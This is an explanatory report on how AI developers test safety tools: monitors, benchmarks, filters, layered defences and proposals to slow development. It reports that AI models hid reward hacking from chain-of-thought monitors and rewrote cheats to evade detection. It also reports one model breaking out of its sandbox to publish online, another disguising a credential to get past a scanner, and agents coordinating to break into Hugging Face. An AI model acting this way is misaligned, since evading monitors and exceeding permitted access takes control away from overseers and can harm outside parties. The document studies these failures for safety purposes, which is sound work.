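During this stage of training, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

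An example with invented numbers shows how a small change in weights can change which answer scores higher. A frank answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has 10% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. If it has 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. The order reverses once feedback has more than a third of the weight.

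OpenAI's offline tests and A/B test both looked good. In the A/B test, the company compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of people using the old one. But no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

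A larger user trial would not have helped, because people often like being flattered, so the fault itself could raise approval figures. A direct test could have caught it. Testers could ask the model the same question several times, changing only the user's stated opinion, and count how often the answer changes to match. They could also have the user describe a bad plan and check whether the model points out its flaws.

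OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the judgement of its testers.

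That criticism is fair, though it is easier to make in hindsight. The testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine. If this happens often, blocking every launch that raised a doubt would stop many harmless updates. Writing a specific test before launch whenever testers have a vague doubt would be less disruptive.

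### A detector that becomes a training target

A measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. For example, user approval is a useful sign of a good answer until a developer trains a model to win approval. A safety detector can become less reliable in the same way.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that was rewarded for writing code that passed tests. The model found ways to pass without solving the problem, such as making the program exit before all the tests had run. GPT-4o, acting as a monitor, caught two such tricks about 95% of the time when it could read the model's chain of thought, and about 60% of the time when it could see only the model's actions.

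The researchers then included the monitor's verdict in the reward. In simplified form:

reward = (1 if the code passes the tests, otherwise 0) − (1 if the monitor sees an intention to cheat, otherwise 0)

If the model can't solve a problem, it earns 0 for failing honestly or for cheating after writing down its plan, but 1 for cheating without writing down the plan. Training therefore favours hidden cheating. The penalty reduced cheating at first, but with more training the model still cheated at a substantial rate and no longer revealed its intention, so the monitor missed it.

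A developer who followed only the monitor's alarm rate would have seen steady improvement. To see the problem, she would have needed a check that plays no part in training, such as extra code tests that the model can't influence, or a person who reads a sample of the solutions.

Anthropic measured a related weakness in the monitoring it used while training Claude Mythos Preview, and published the results in April 2026. It took examples of cheating that its monitor reliably caught and had the model rewrite them to be harder to detect. After a single rewrite, the monitor still flagged every kind of cheating often enough for Anthropic to treat it as a severe problem. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 40% of the kinds of cheating less often than that. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't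 train its models against this monitor, but the result is still a reasonable indication of what such training might do.

Developers have broadly adopted the lesson. In July 2025, researchers from several competing companies and other organisations jointly published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which warned that supervising the chain of thought directly could make it a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) to prefer, other things being equal, not to train the reasoning to look nice. In April 2026 OpenAI released data and code for measuring how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, and added results to the system cards of several models.

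Anthropic also applies the principle to its other detectors, keeping its monitors and audits out of training. When one of them reveals a problem, the company recreates the problem in a simple separate test, then trains on data that resembles neither the test nor the cases where the problem first appeared. For example, when its models refused too many requests about AI safety research, it traced the refusals to an imbalance between existing data sets. It corrected the imbalance without training on any requests about safety research, so an improvement on those requests would be evidence that it had found the cause.

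### Training on the chain of thought by accident

A policy against training on the chain of thought works only if the training software implements it correctly. During the training of Mythos Preview, an error gave the programs that assign rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of attempts at training tasks. The error affected tasks such as office work and operating a computer through its screen, and it had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning.

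Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, points out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a smaller error of the same kind had occurred earlier, with Opus 4.6. It argues that someone who inspected the exact input to the reward program in 100 random episodes would probably have noticed the larger error. The chance that such a sample includes a faulty episode depends on how common those episodes are.

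| Model | Share of episodes affected | Chance that a sample of 100 includes one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | 99.98% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | at least 2.7% | at least 94% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | up to 1.5% | up to 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier error | under 0.01% | under 1% |

The figure for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes from a report by Webull, an investment platform, on a later Anthropic disclosure. Webull says new controls should bring the share below 0.1%. Errors that rare are hard to find by manual sampling. Redwood Research suggests an automated check that changes only the chain of thought in recorded episodes and tests whether the reward changes. If it does, the reward program must be using the chain of thought.

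OpenAI built an automated system to detect accidental grading of a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, and found that it had made this mistake with several models. The company's investigation found no clear damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. OpenAI's score for how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant, and access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the rewards.

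But the review also describes damage that this evidence would not show. Suppose the model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and lost reward only in those. If 1.5% of episodes were affected, this would happen in 15 episodes per million. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Training might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning, and the score would hardly move. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed signs of this kind at perhaps 3%.

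Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward may also not be enough to keep it monitorable. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions, but never rewarded or penalised the reasoning. One task set a word limit but rewarded the model for exceeding it. Another asked the model to compare answers that people liked equally, and rewarded it more for favouring those from Google's Gemini over those from Claude. The third rewarded code that passed only some of the tests.

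The models learned to do what earned the reward, but they mostly kept discussing the instructions in their reasoning. Some wrote answers three times longer than the limit after reasoning about how to stay within it. On average, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the outputs that broke the instructions in this way.

Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had a language model examine outputs and their rewards, guess what the reward favoured, and add that guess to the training prompts. The models then wrote much more openly about the real reward, and the two measures of monitorability rose by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points. It isn't certain how far either result applies to commercial training, where most rewards presumably agree with the instructions most of the time.

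Both findings complicate the advice not to supervise a model's chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues themselves accept that supervision might be worthwhile if it made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor. A developer can judge this trade-off only by measuring behaviour and monitorability separately, with tests kept out of training.

### Scores that measure something else

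A benchmark can be accurate and free from interference and still not measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether scores on popular safety benchmarks simply rise as models become more capable. If they do, a company could train a larger model, get a better score, and present this as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

They first gave each model a capability score, based on 12 benchmarks of abilities such as mathematics and general knowledge:

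capability score of model i = Σ over benchmarks j of (w_j × B_ij)

Here B_ij is model i's result on benchmark j, rescaled so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. Principal component analysis, a standard method, chooses the weights w_j so that the single score captures as much of the variation among the models as possible. For 26 chat models, the score captured 70.8% of the variation.

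The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that both rankings put the models in the same order, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated.

| Benchmark of alignment with human preferences | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power used in training |
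|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.621 | 0.615 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers in multi-turn conversations, was at least as closely related to general capability as a typical capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues found similarly high correlations with general capability for many other safety benchmarks, and recommend that developers of new ones publish this correlation.

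A benchmark with a high correlation may still measure something about safety, since a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But then the improvement would have come without any safety research. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because random scores would have one too. The sample also ranged from a very small model to some of the strongest open models of the time. The correlation could be much weaker among models of similar ability, which are the ones a company usually compares.

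To test more directly whether a training method makes models safer, a developer can train two versions of the same model, one with the method and one without. She can then check whether the method raises the safety score by more than any change in capability would predict.

Capability is only one of the things a benchmark may measure by mistake. In *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found frequent problems in how designers defined and measured what they wanted to test. Only 16% of the benchmarks included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a small rise in a safety score is due to chance.

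### Trusting the developer's own figures

Buyers of a tool usually know its accuracy only from the company that made it. Hundreds of American hospitals had this problem with a model from Epic, a large supplier of patient-record software. The model predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUROC was only 0.63.

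At the threshold the researchers examined, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of them. It still missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, 67% of those who had it. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, or about seven false alerts for every true one. Many of the true alerts were for patients whom doctors were already treating. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of those with sepsis.

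The study covers one hospital and doesn't show whether the model helped or harmed patients there. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how they define sepsis, so a hospital buying the model needs results from its own patients.

An ordinary test revealed the problem. A hospital can try the model on past records, or run it on current patients without acting on its output, and compare the results with later diagnoses. Outsiders find it much harder to test AI companies' safety tools, because they have neither the private conversations nor the detector. They can more easily attack published defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that many of these defences failed under stronger tests than their developers had used.

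### When people relax other safeguards

A tool that misses most cases can still be useful if everything else stays the same. It does the most damage when people relax another safeguard because of it. Suppose that staff catch a share a of the cases on their own, a new tool catches a share d, and the two make their mistakes independently. If staff become less careful because the tool is there, and now catch only a share a′, more cases go undetected than before whenever

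(1 − a′)(1 − d) > 1 − a

The sepsis model caught 33% of cases. If doctors had caught 80% in time without it (an invented figure), the tool's benefit would disappear once they caught fewer than about 70% on their own. With a tool this weak, even a modest loss of attention outweighs the gain. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether doctors became less attentive, so the sepsis case only shows how the damage could happen. The AI-text classifier case has the same limit, since nobody counted how many teachers stopped looking for other evidence.

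The GPT-4o update fits the explanation better. OpenAI approved the release because its tests and user trials looked good, and it set aside the doubts of people who had used the model. The harm came from an approval that OpenAI probably wouldn't have given if it had known that its tests couldn't detect sycophancy.

Training against a monitor damages the monitor even if every other safeguard stays in place. How much this matters depends on how heavily developers rely on the monitor. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's argument for the safety of its models did not depend much on reading their chains of thought, so the accidental training weakened that argument less than it might have. False alarms also do harm even if no one relaxes a safeguard, as when a classifier blocks a chemist's legitimate question.

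A company can also rely on a tool that isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on conversations with the company's contractors. According to Webull, Anthropic said that it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps could exist elsewhere. To find this gap, someone had to send a request that the classifiers should block through every route to the models, and repeat the check whenever the company added a new route. More thorough red-teaming of the classifiers would not have revealed it.

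## Why deploy before testing is complete?

Many researchers think that finishing the tests on every safety tool before switching it on would often do more harm than good, because people go without protection while the tests run and some faults appear only in use. Most of their published arguments concern new models, which are riskier to release than tools because they can bring new dangers. Adding a filter to a model that people already use mainly brings false alarms, as long as nobody relaxes another safeguard because of it.

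### Some failures appear only in use

Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a system, learns from what happens, and uses the lessons to make the next system safer. *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company's statement of principles from early 2025, explains that OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all intellectual work at least as well as people, to arrive in one sudden jump. Before such a jump, a company can do little except practise caution, so OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems. If each one resembles the next, experience with the current system is the best guide to the one that follows, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

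Testers mostly look for problems they have already thought of, and real use produces others. OpenAI found out how far off one of its forecasts for GPT-5.4 was only by comparing it with real use. In July 2026, after an internal trial revealed failures that its tests had missed, OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do. Testing should still start before release. The company recommends starting with limited access and close monitoring, being able to pause or withdraw the model, and turning each failure into a new test before giving more people access.

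Iteration works only if someone notices the failures. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI alignment researcher Wentworth (2022) imagines an executive who pays software developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers can do this by fixing faults or by making the program fail without a message. The dashboard improves either way, but hidden faults accumulate. Wentworth thinks training models on people's ratings has the same effect, because it rewards any flaw that the raters overlook. The sycophancy in GPT-4o is a mild example.

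Developers may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a future model to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works and publishes the plans. He never asks whether it would be easy to turn into a bomb, and no amount of testing it as a generator would lead him to ask. Some harms also take a long time to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its damage to people's health became clear only after decades of widespread use. Wentworth accepts that iteration works well in most fields, and that if it works for AI, people will probably fix the problems. He concludes that safety research should concentrate on the cases where iteration fails.

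Early use of a safety tool quickly teaches the developer about false alarms, because a chemist whose harmless question gets blocked can complain. It reveals little about misses unless the developer also searches for them, since an attacker who gets past the filter has good reason not to report it. Anthropic searched for misses by running more powerful classifiers over past conversations.

Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, praised OpenAI for taking its model offline in July and reporting candidly on what had happened, but argued that iteration works only if developers use it to find the underlying problem. If a model looks for ways out of the sealed environment that contains it, closing each hole as it appears leaves the tendency in place. He compares this kind of patching to sitting on a time bomb, because a more capable model will probably find holes that nobody has closed.

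Some failures also leave no chance to try again. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the risk of human extinction from AI. Its paper *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* treats uncertainty as a reason for delay. It argues that if there is a decent chance that a superintelligent system would kill everyone, developers should wait until they know how to prevent that. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to where the company placed the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he thought its statement favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

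OpenAI accepts part of this objection. It expects that some future models may be too risky for general release, and might limit those to trusted users or release only the tools they develop. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also requires safeguards before deployment for certain severe risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. To qualify, a risk must be measurable and "instantaneous or irremediable", among other conditions. The requirement that it be measurable excludes many of the hidden problems that worry Wentworth. The framework lists sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards separately, as research topics for which OpenAI is still developing tests.

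### Models change faster than long studies finish

A common measure of progress in AI is the length of the tasks that models can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that this length doubles every 4.2 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic estimated that it doubles roughly every four. If it doubles every four months, then by the end of a one-year study models can handle tasks eight times as long as at the start, and by the end of a two-year study, 64 times as long.

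Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, argues that a mature understanding of AI's risks could easily take decades. He therefore wants companies to develop safety practices as they develop products, by releasing an early version, noticing what goes wrong and revising it. His main example is the if-then commitment, a company's promise to add a certain protection if its models reach a certain level of ability. He accepts that early versions will be vague and poorly justified compared with risk assessments in industries such as nuclear power. He suggests that critics focus less on this lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its commitments and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed.

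Karnofsky is writing about company policies, and revising a policy is easier than undoing the consequences of a missed attack. But the argument also applies to tools. A two-year study of a filter may produce excellent evidence about a model that hardly anyone uses by the time the study ends.

Evidence from early deployment also goes out of date quickly because models change fast. OpenAI reports that test environments may look artificial to new models even if they seemed realistic to the previous generation, so it has to keep checking whether its results still predict behaviour in use. Shire and Kim found that a model update could multiply a probe's false alarms by 15. A year of trouble-free use with older models is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work on a new one.

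Rapid progress is a better argument for short, repeatable tests than for skipping tests. An operator can run a stored set of prompts through every new model but can't repeat a two-year study each time. Some findings also outlast model updates. A probe's miss rate may change with the next update, but averaging its scores over a very long prompt will still hide a short attack, because the rest of the prompt dilutes the attack's effect on the average.

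### Several imperfect layers now, or a better one later

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, proposes catching and correcting alignment failures, much as bumpers in a bowling alley keep a ball out of the gutters. Bowman thinks that models able to do much of AI research may arrive within a couple of years, and that nobody will understand alignment well enough by then to predict whether a particular attempt at it will succeed. Under his proposal, developers would audit a model several times during training, using many different methods. If one of them gave a warning, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Monitoring after release would provide another chance to catch problems.

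Bowman doesn't consider any of these methods reliable enough to use alone. He expects about six of them together, each developed to a high standard, to catch dangerous misalignment in any early system of roughly human ability. To avoid detection, a model would have to keep its harmful intentions out of its written reasoning and the activations researchers can read, and distinguish tests from real opportunities to cause harm. As evidence, he points out that researchers have seen almost no naturally occurring case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. That is somewhat reassuring, but researchers would not have noticed a case that none of their methods could detect.

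OpenAI also uses layers, and compares them to safety practice in aerospace and nuclear power, where an accident happens only if every layer fails. How much protection this gives depends on whether the layers fail together. Suppose that each of three layers misses 10% of attacks. If they make their mistakes independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one attack in 1,000. Now suppose that 5% of attacks use a trick that defeats every layer, perhaps because the developer trained all three on similar data. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. The share that gets past all three is then

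0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

or one attack in 20, which is fifty times as many. Separate tests of the three layers would give the same results in both cases.

| Attacks that defeat every layer | Each layer's miss rate | Attacks that get past all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If three layers all miss the same 5% of attacks, a fourth of the same kind would make almost no difference. A layer that misses half of all attacks, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the share of attacks that gets through from 5% to 2.5%. Developers should therefore look for a tool with different weaknesses, even if it scores poorly on its own.

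Imperfect layers can be much better than nothing while a better tool is in development. If a model in use faces 1,000 attacks a month and the better tool is a year away, 12,000 attacks succeed without the layers. About 600 succeed if the layers share the 5% blind spot, and 12 if they are independent. But this comparison assumes people will use the model during that year anyway. If the company could hold the model back until the better tool was ready, none of those 600 attacks would happen.

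Testers have to attack all the layers at once to find blind spots that the layers share. Bowman suggests giving researchers full knowledge of the defences and asking them to build a deliberately misaligned model that passes every check. If they succeed, the developer knows that the defences are inadequate, but failure is weaker evidence that the defences work, because a model could be misaligned in ways the researchers didn't try.

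Bowman also warns that repeated attempts can wear out the checks. Suppose that each round of training produces a well-aligned model with probability a, and a misaligned one that passes every check with probability u. The developer catches all the other misaligned models and tries again. Among the models that eventually pass, the misaligned share is

u / (a + u)

Suppose each training attempt has a 50% chance of producing an aligned model and a 1% chance of producing a misaligned model that passes the checks. About 2% of passing models are then misaligned. If the chance of an aligned model is only 2%, that share rises to 33%, even though misaligned models get through just as often. A long run of failures suggests that the chance of an aligned model is low, so the developer should trust the next success less. The real risk may be higher, because each change to the training might hide the warning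 sign without removing its cause. Bowman thinks that a developer with a full set of excellent checks might repeat the process thousands of times without much damage, but that with two or three checks and bad luck, even a handful of rounds could end in failure.

Bowman limits the argument to early systems. A model far better than people at reasoning about AI safety might get past the checks in ways no human tester had thought of. He hopes that by then the earlier systems will be doing much of the safety research, which makes it especially important that those systems are trustworthy.

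OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a layered system in which the main protection changes during development. During training, when OpenAI knows least about whether a model is aligned, it relies more on monitoring and on keeping the model off the live internet. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. OpenAI decided not to rely on containment alone after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

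### Practical tasks give quicker feedback than full understanding

Interpretability researchers have faced a similar choice between a tool they can use soon and an explanation that may take many years. The more ambitious among them long hoped to explain a network's workings completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead recommend starting from a concrete safety problem, choosing a task that stands in for it and has measurable results, and trying simple methods before complicated ones.

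A measurable task lets researchers find out when they are wrong. A description of a model's internal workings can be detailed and persuasive without being true, but a probe that misses most attacks on a test set has clearly failed. If Google's team had not compared sparse autoencoders with simple baselines, for example, it might have spent years improving them on measures that had little to do with safety. This approach tends to produce probes that need little compute, like those now used with Gemini.

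Success on the chosen task may not carry over to the real problem. Wentworth quotes another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, who argues that trial and error works for goals that people can measure easily over short periods. A campaigner can experiment to learn what persuades a voter, but not what would help the voter decide well. Likewise, researchers can quickly improve a detector's score on staged lies, but the resulting tool may not detect real deception, which is their goal.

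A developer can reduce this risk by testing each tool on several different tasks and saving some of them for a final test. But if all the available tasks involve crude or staged deception, good results are weak evidence that the tool will work against a model that deceives well. To justify relying on the tool against such a model, researchers may need the deeper understanding that the pragmatic approach postpones.

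### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how these considerations combine. A developer has a promising tool and is still testing it. It works with probability p, in which case it prevents h units of harm for each week of use. If it doesn't work, people's misplaced reliance on it adds g units of harm a week. Deploying it during the test period reduces expected harm if

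p × h > (1 − p) × g

Suppose that p is 0.7 and h is 10, so the expected benefit is 7 units a week.

| Harm added by misplaced reliance (g) | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | Deploy |
| 15 | 7 | 4.5 | Deploy |
| 30 | 7 | 9 | Wait |

The two sides are equal when g is about 23. If g is 30, a developer should deploy only if p is above 0.75. Few people could say with confidence whether an untested tool's chance of working is 70% or 75%, so two reasonable developers could reach opposite decisions. Reducing g is usually more practical than estimating p more precisely. If the developer keeps every other safeguard in place and grants no new permissions, g is close to zero, and even a doubtful tool may be worth deploying.

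The earlier example of 100 harmful conversations a day shows where g comes from. The new detector catches 90% of them if it works and 20% if it doesn't.

| Decision | Harmful conversations that get through if the detector works | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the old safeguard | 50 | 50 |
| Use both | 5 | 40 |
| Replace the old safeguard with the detector | 10 | 80 |

Replacing the old safeguard with the detector prevents 40 harmful conversations if the detector works and adds 30 if it doesn't, so it reduces expected harm only if the detector is more than 43% likely to work. Even then, using both is better, so the developer would need another reason to remove the old safeguard, such as its cost.

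The model leaves out several costs, and over-blocking is the most obvious. A filter that refuses legitimate questions does so whether or not it stops attackers. If this costs c units a week, the condition becomes

p × h > (1 − p) × g + c

With g at 15 and c at 3, the right-hand side is 7.5, and waiting becomes slightly better. A filter that blocked enough useful work could fail this test even if nobody relied on it. Deployment also takes staff time and lets attackers study the tool before the developer has finished improving it.

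Reliance can also grow over time. Suppose g starts at zero and rises by 3 units a week as staff get used to the tool and check less themselves. With no over-blocking, early deployment helps at first, but after about eight weeks the expected harm exceeds the benefit. A developer who deploys before testing is complete therefore needs to set a date for reviewing the decision and measure whether staff are checking less.

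A tool that usually prevents small harms but occasionally helps to justify releasing a catastrophic model may appear to have a good expected value, because nobody knows the probability of the catastrophe. Guessing the probability doesn't solve this problem. MIRI's argument for waiting is strongest in such cases, and weakest for a filter on a model that is already in public use and will stay there.

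### Slowing capabilities so that testing can catch up

So far the choice has been between deploying a tool early and waiting while models continue to improve. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes slowing model development instead (Amodei, 2026). He was worried that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and that more capable agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He wants companies to take the time they need to align and safeguard their models, without halting training altogether.

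Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models far more informative, and believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists more time for testing and evaluation among the plan's purposes.

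Slower AI progress would help testers because their evidence would stay relevant for longer. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would grow 2.8-fold during a year-long study rather than eightfold. A company would also feel less pressure to treat an unfinished test as good enough.

Under the proposal, companies would give outside evaluators about the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) reports that the company has begun working with such evaluators, and it outlines possible legislation. Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable,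 partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

One of his suggestions is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Sixty days would be enough for a month of shadow running and some red-teaming, but not for a long study of how people come to rely on a tool. A company could also still sell the model to customers during the wait, with filters it had barely tested.

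In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the waiting period but argues that the plan does far too little. His group, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, used its own model to estimate the effects.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
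| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are middle estimates from very wide ranges. The figures for the longer period assume that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this postponement alone delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

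Lifland expects making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz also doubts that good management and moderate caution will be enough. He agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but does not expect this to last.

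Another objection is that outsiders can't check whether a company has slowed down. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the independent newsletter TechTrenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are complete. Its 14-day rule exempts safety research, and the company itself decides what counts as safety research rather than capabilities work. The author still believes that Anthropic moved the date, because the company had also disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Evaluators with employee-like access could answer much of this objection if they are free to publish their findings.

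Governments may not cooperate either. Alberto's newsletter article on the politics of the proposal, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That suspicion is hard to dispel because Amodei wants to combine cooperation on safety with continued limits on China's access to advanced chips.

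OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI to advance as fast as confidence in its safety allows, with coordinated slowdowns when necessary, according to Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (2026). Under that rule, the pace of development depends on safety test results, so companies would go faster if a test missed a serious flaw. Lifland's group would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than make progress depend on improvements in safety. Regulators could enforce such a limit without first deciding whether a monitor or an audit works, though it would also slow the development of safe models.

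## What happened when OpenAI had to rebuild its monitoring quickly in 2026?

OpenAI had slowed some of its work before Amodei published his essay, because its monitoring had not kept up with its agents. Between early summer and the end of October 2026, the company withdrew a model, paused some training twice, and built a new monitoring system, which it began using before it knew how much the system would miss.

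### The long-horizon model

The withdrawn model could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let a limited group of staff use it under monitoring. When it ran into a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user.

In one example OpenAI gives, its model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions were to publish on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then published its entry. In another case, a scanner blocked the model for using an access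 credential, so it disguised the credential and carried on.

OpenAI took the model away from its users until it had better safeguards. An OpenAI employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* called the model "well loved" and said taking it down had slowed the company's internal work.

OpenAI tested the new monitor, which reviews a whole run instead of single actions, by putting the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than the old ones had, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed command would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out before it could run. The low rating may therefore be partly due to luck.

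A rerun like this is hard to interpret. The model may act differently the second time, because its outputs vary at random and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every environment perfectly. If nothing bad happens, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may not have tried anything. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It had made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious, and kept tuning them to interrupt people less.

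### Evaluations without monitors

OpenAI published that account on 20 July. The same day, its security staff found evidence that agents in its cybersecurity evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that involve finding and exploiting software weaknesses, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. They then looked for solutions on the internet, which they were not supposed to be able to reach.

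OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chains of thought, but they did not run on these evaluations, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The company had also left out the filters and instructions it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. That is a good reason to remove a filter that would refuse the tasks, but not to leave out a monitor that only alerts staff, since the agents would have got the same scores with or without it.

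Other warnings did reach people. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the sequence.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled later alerts did not learn how much this mattered |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
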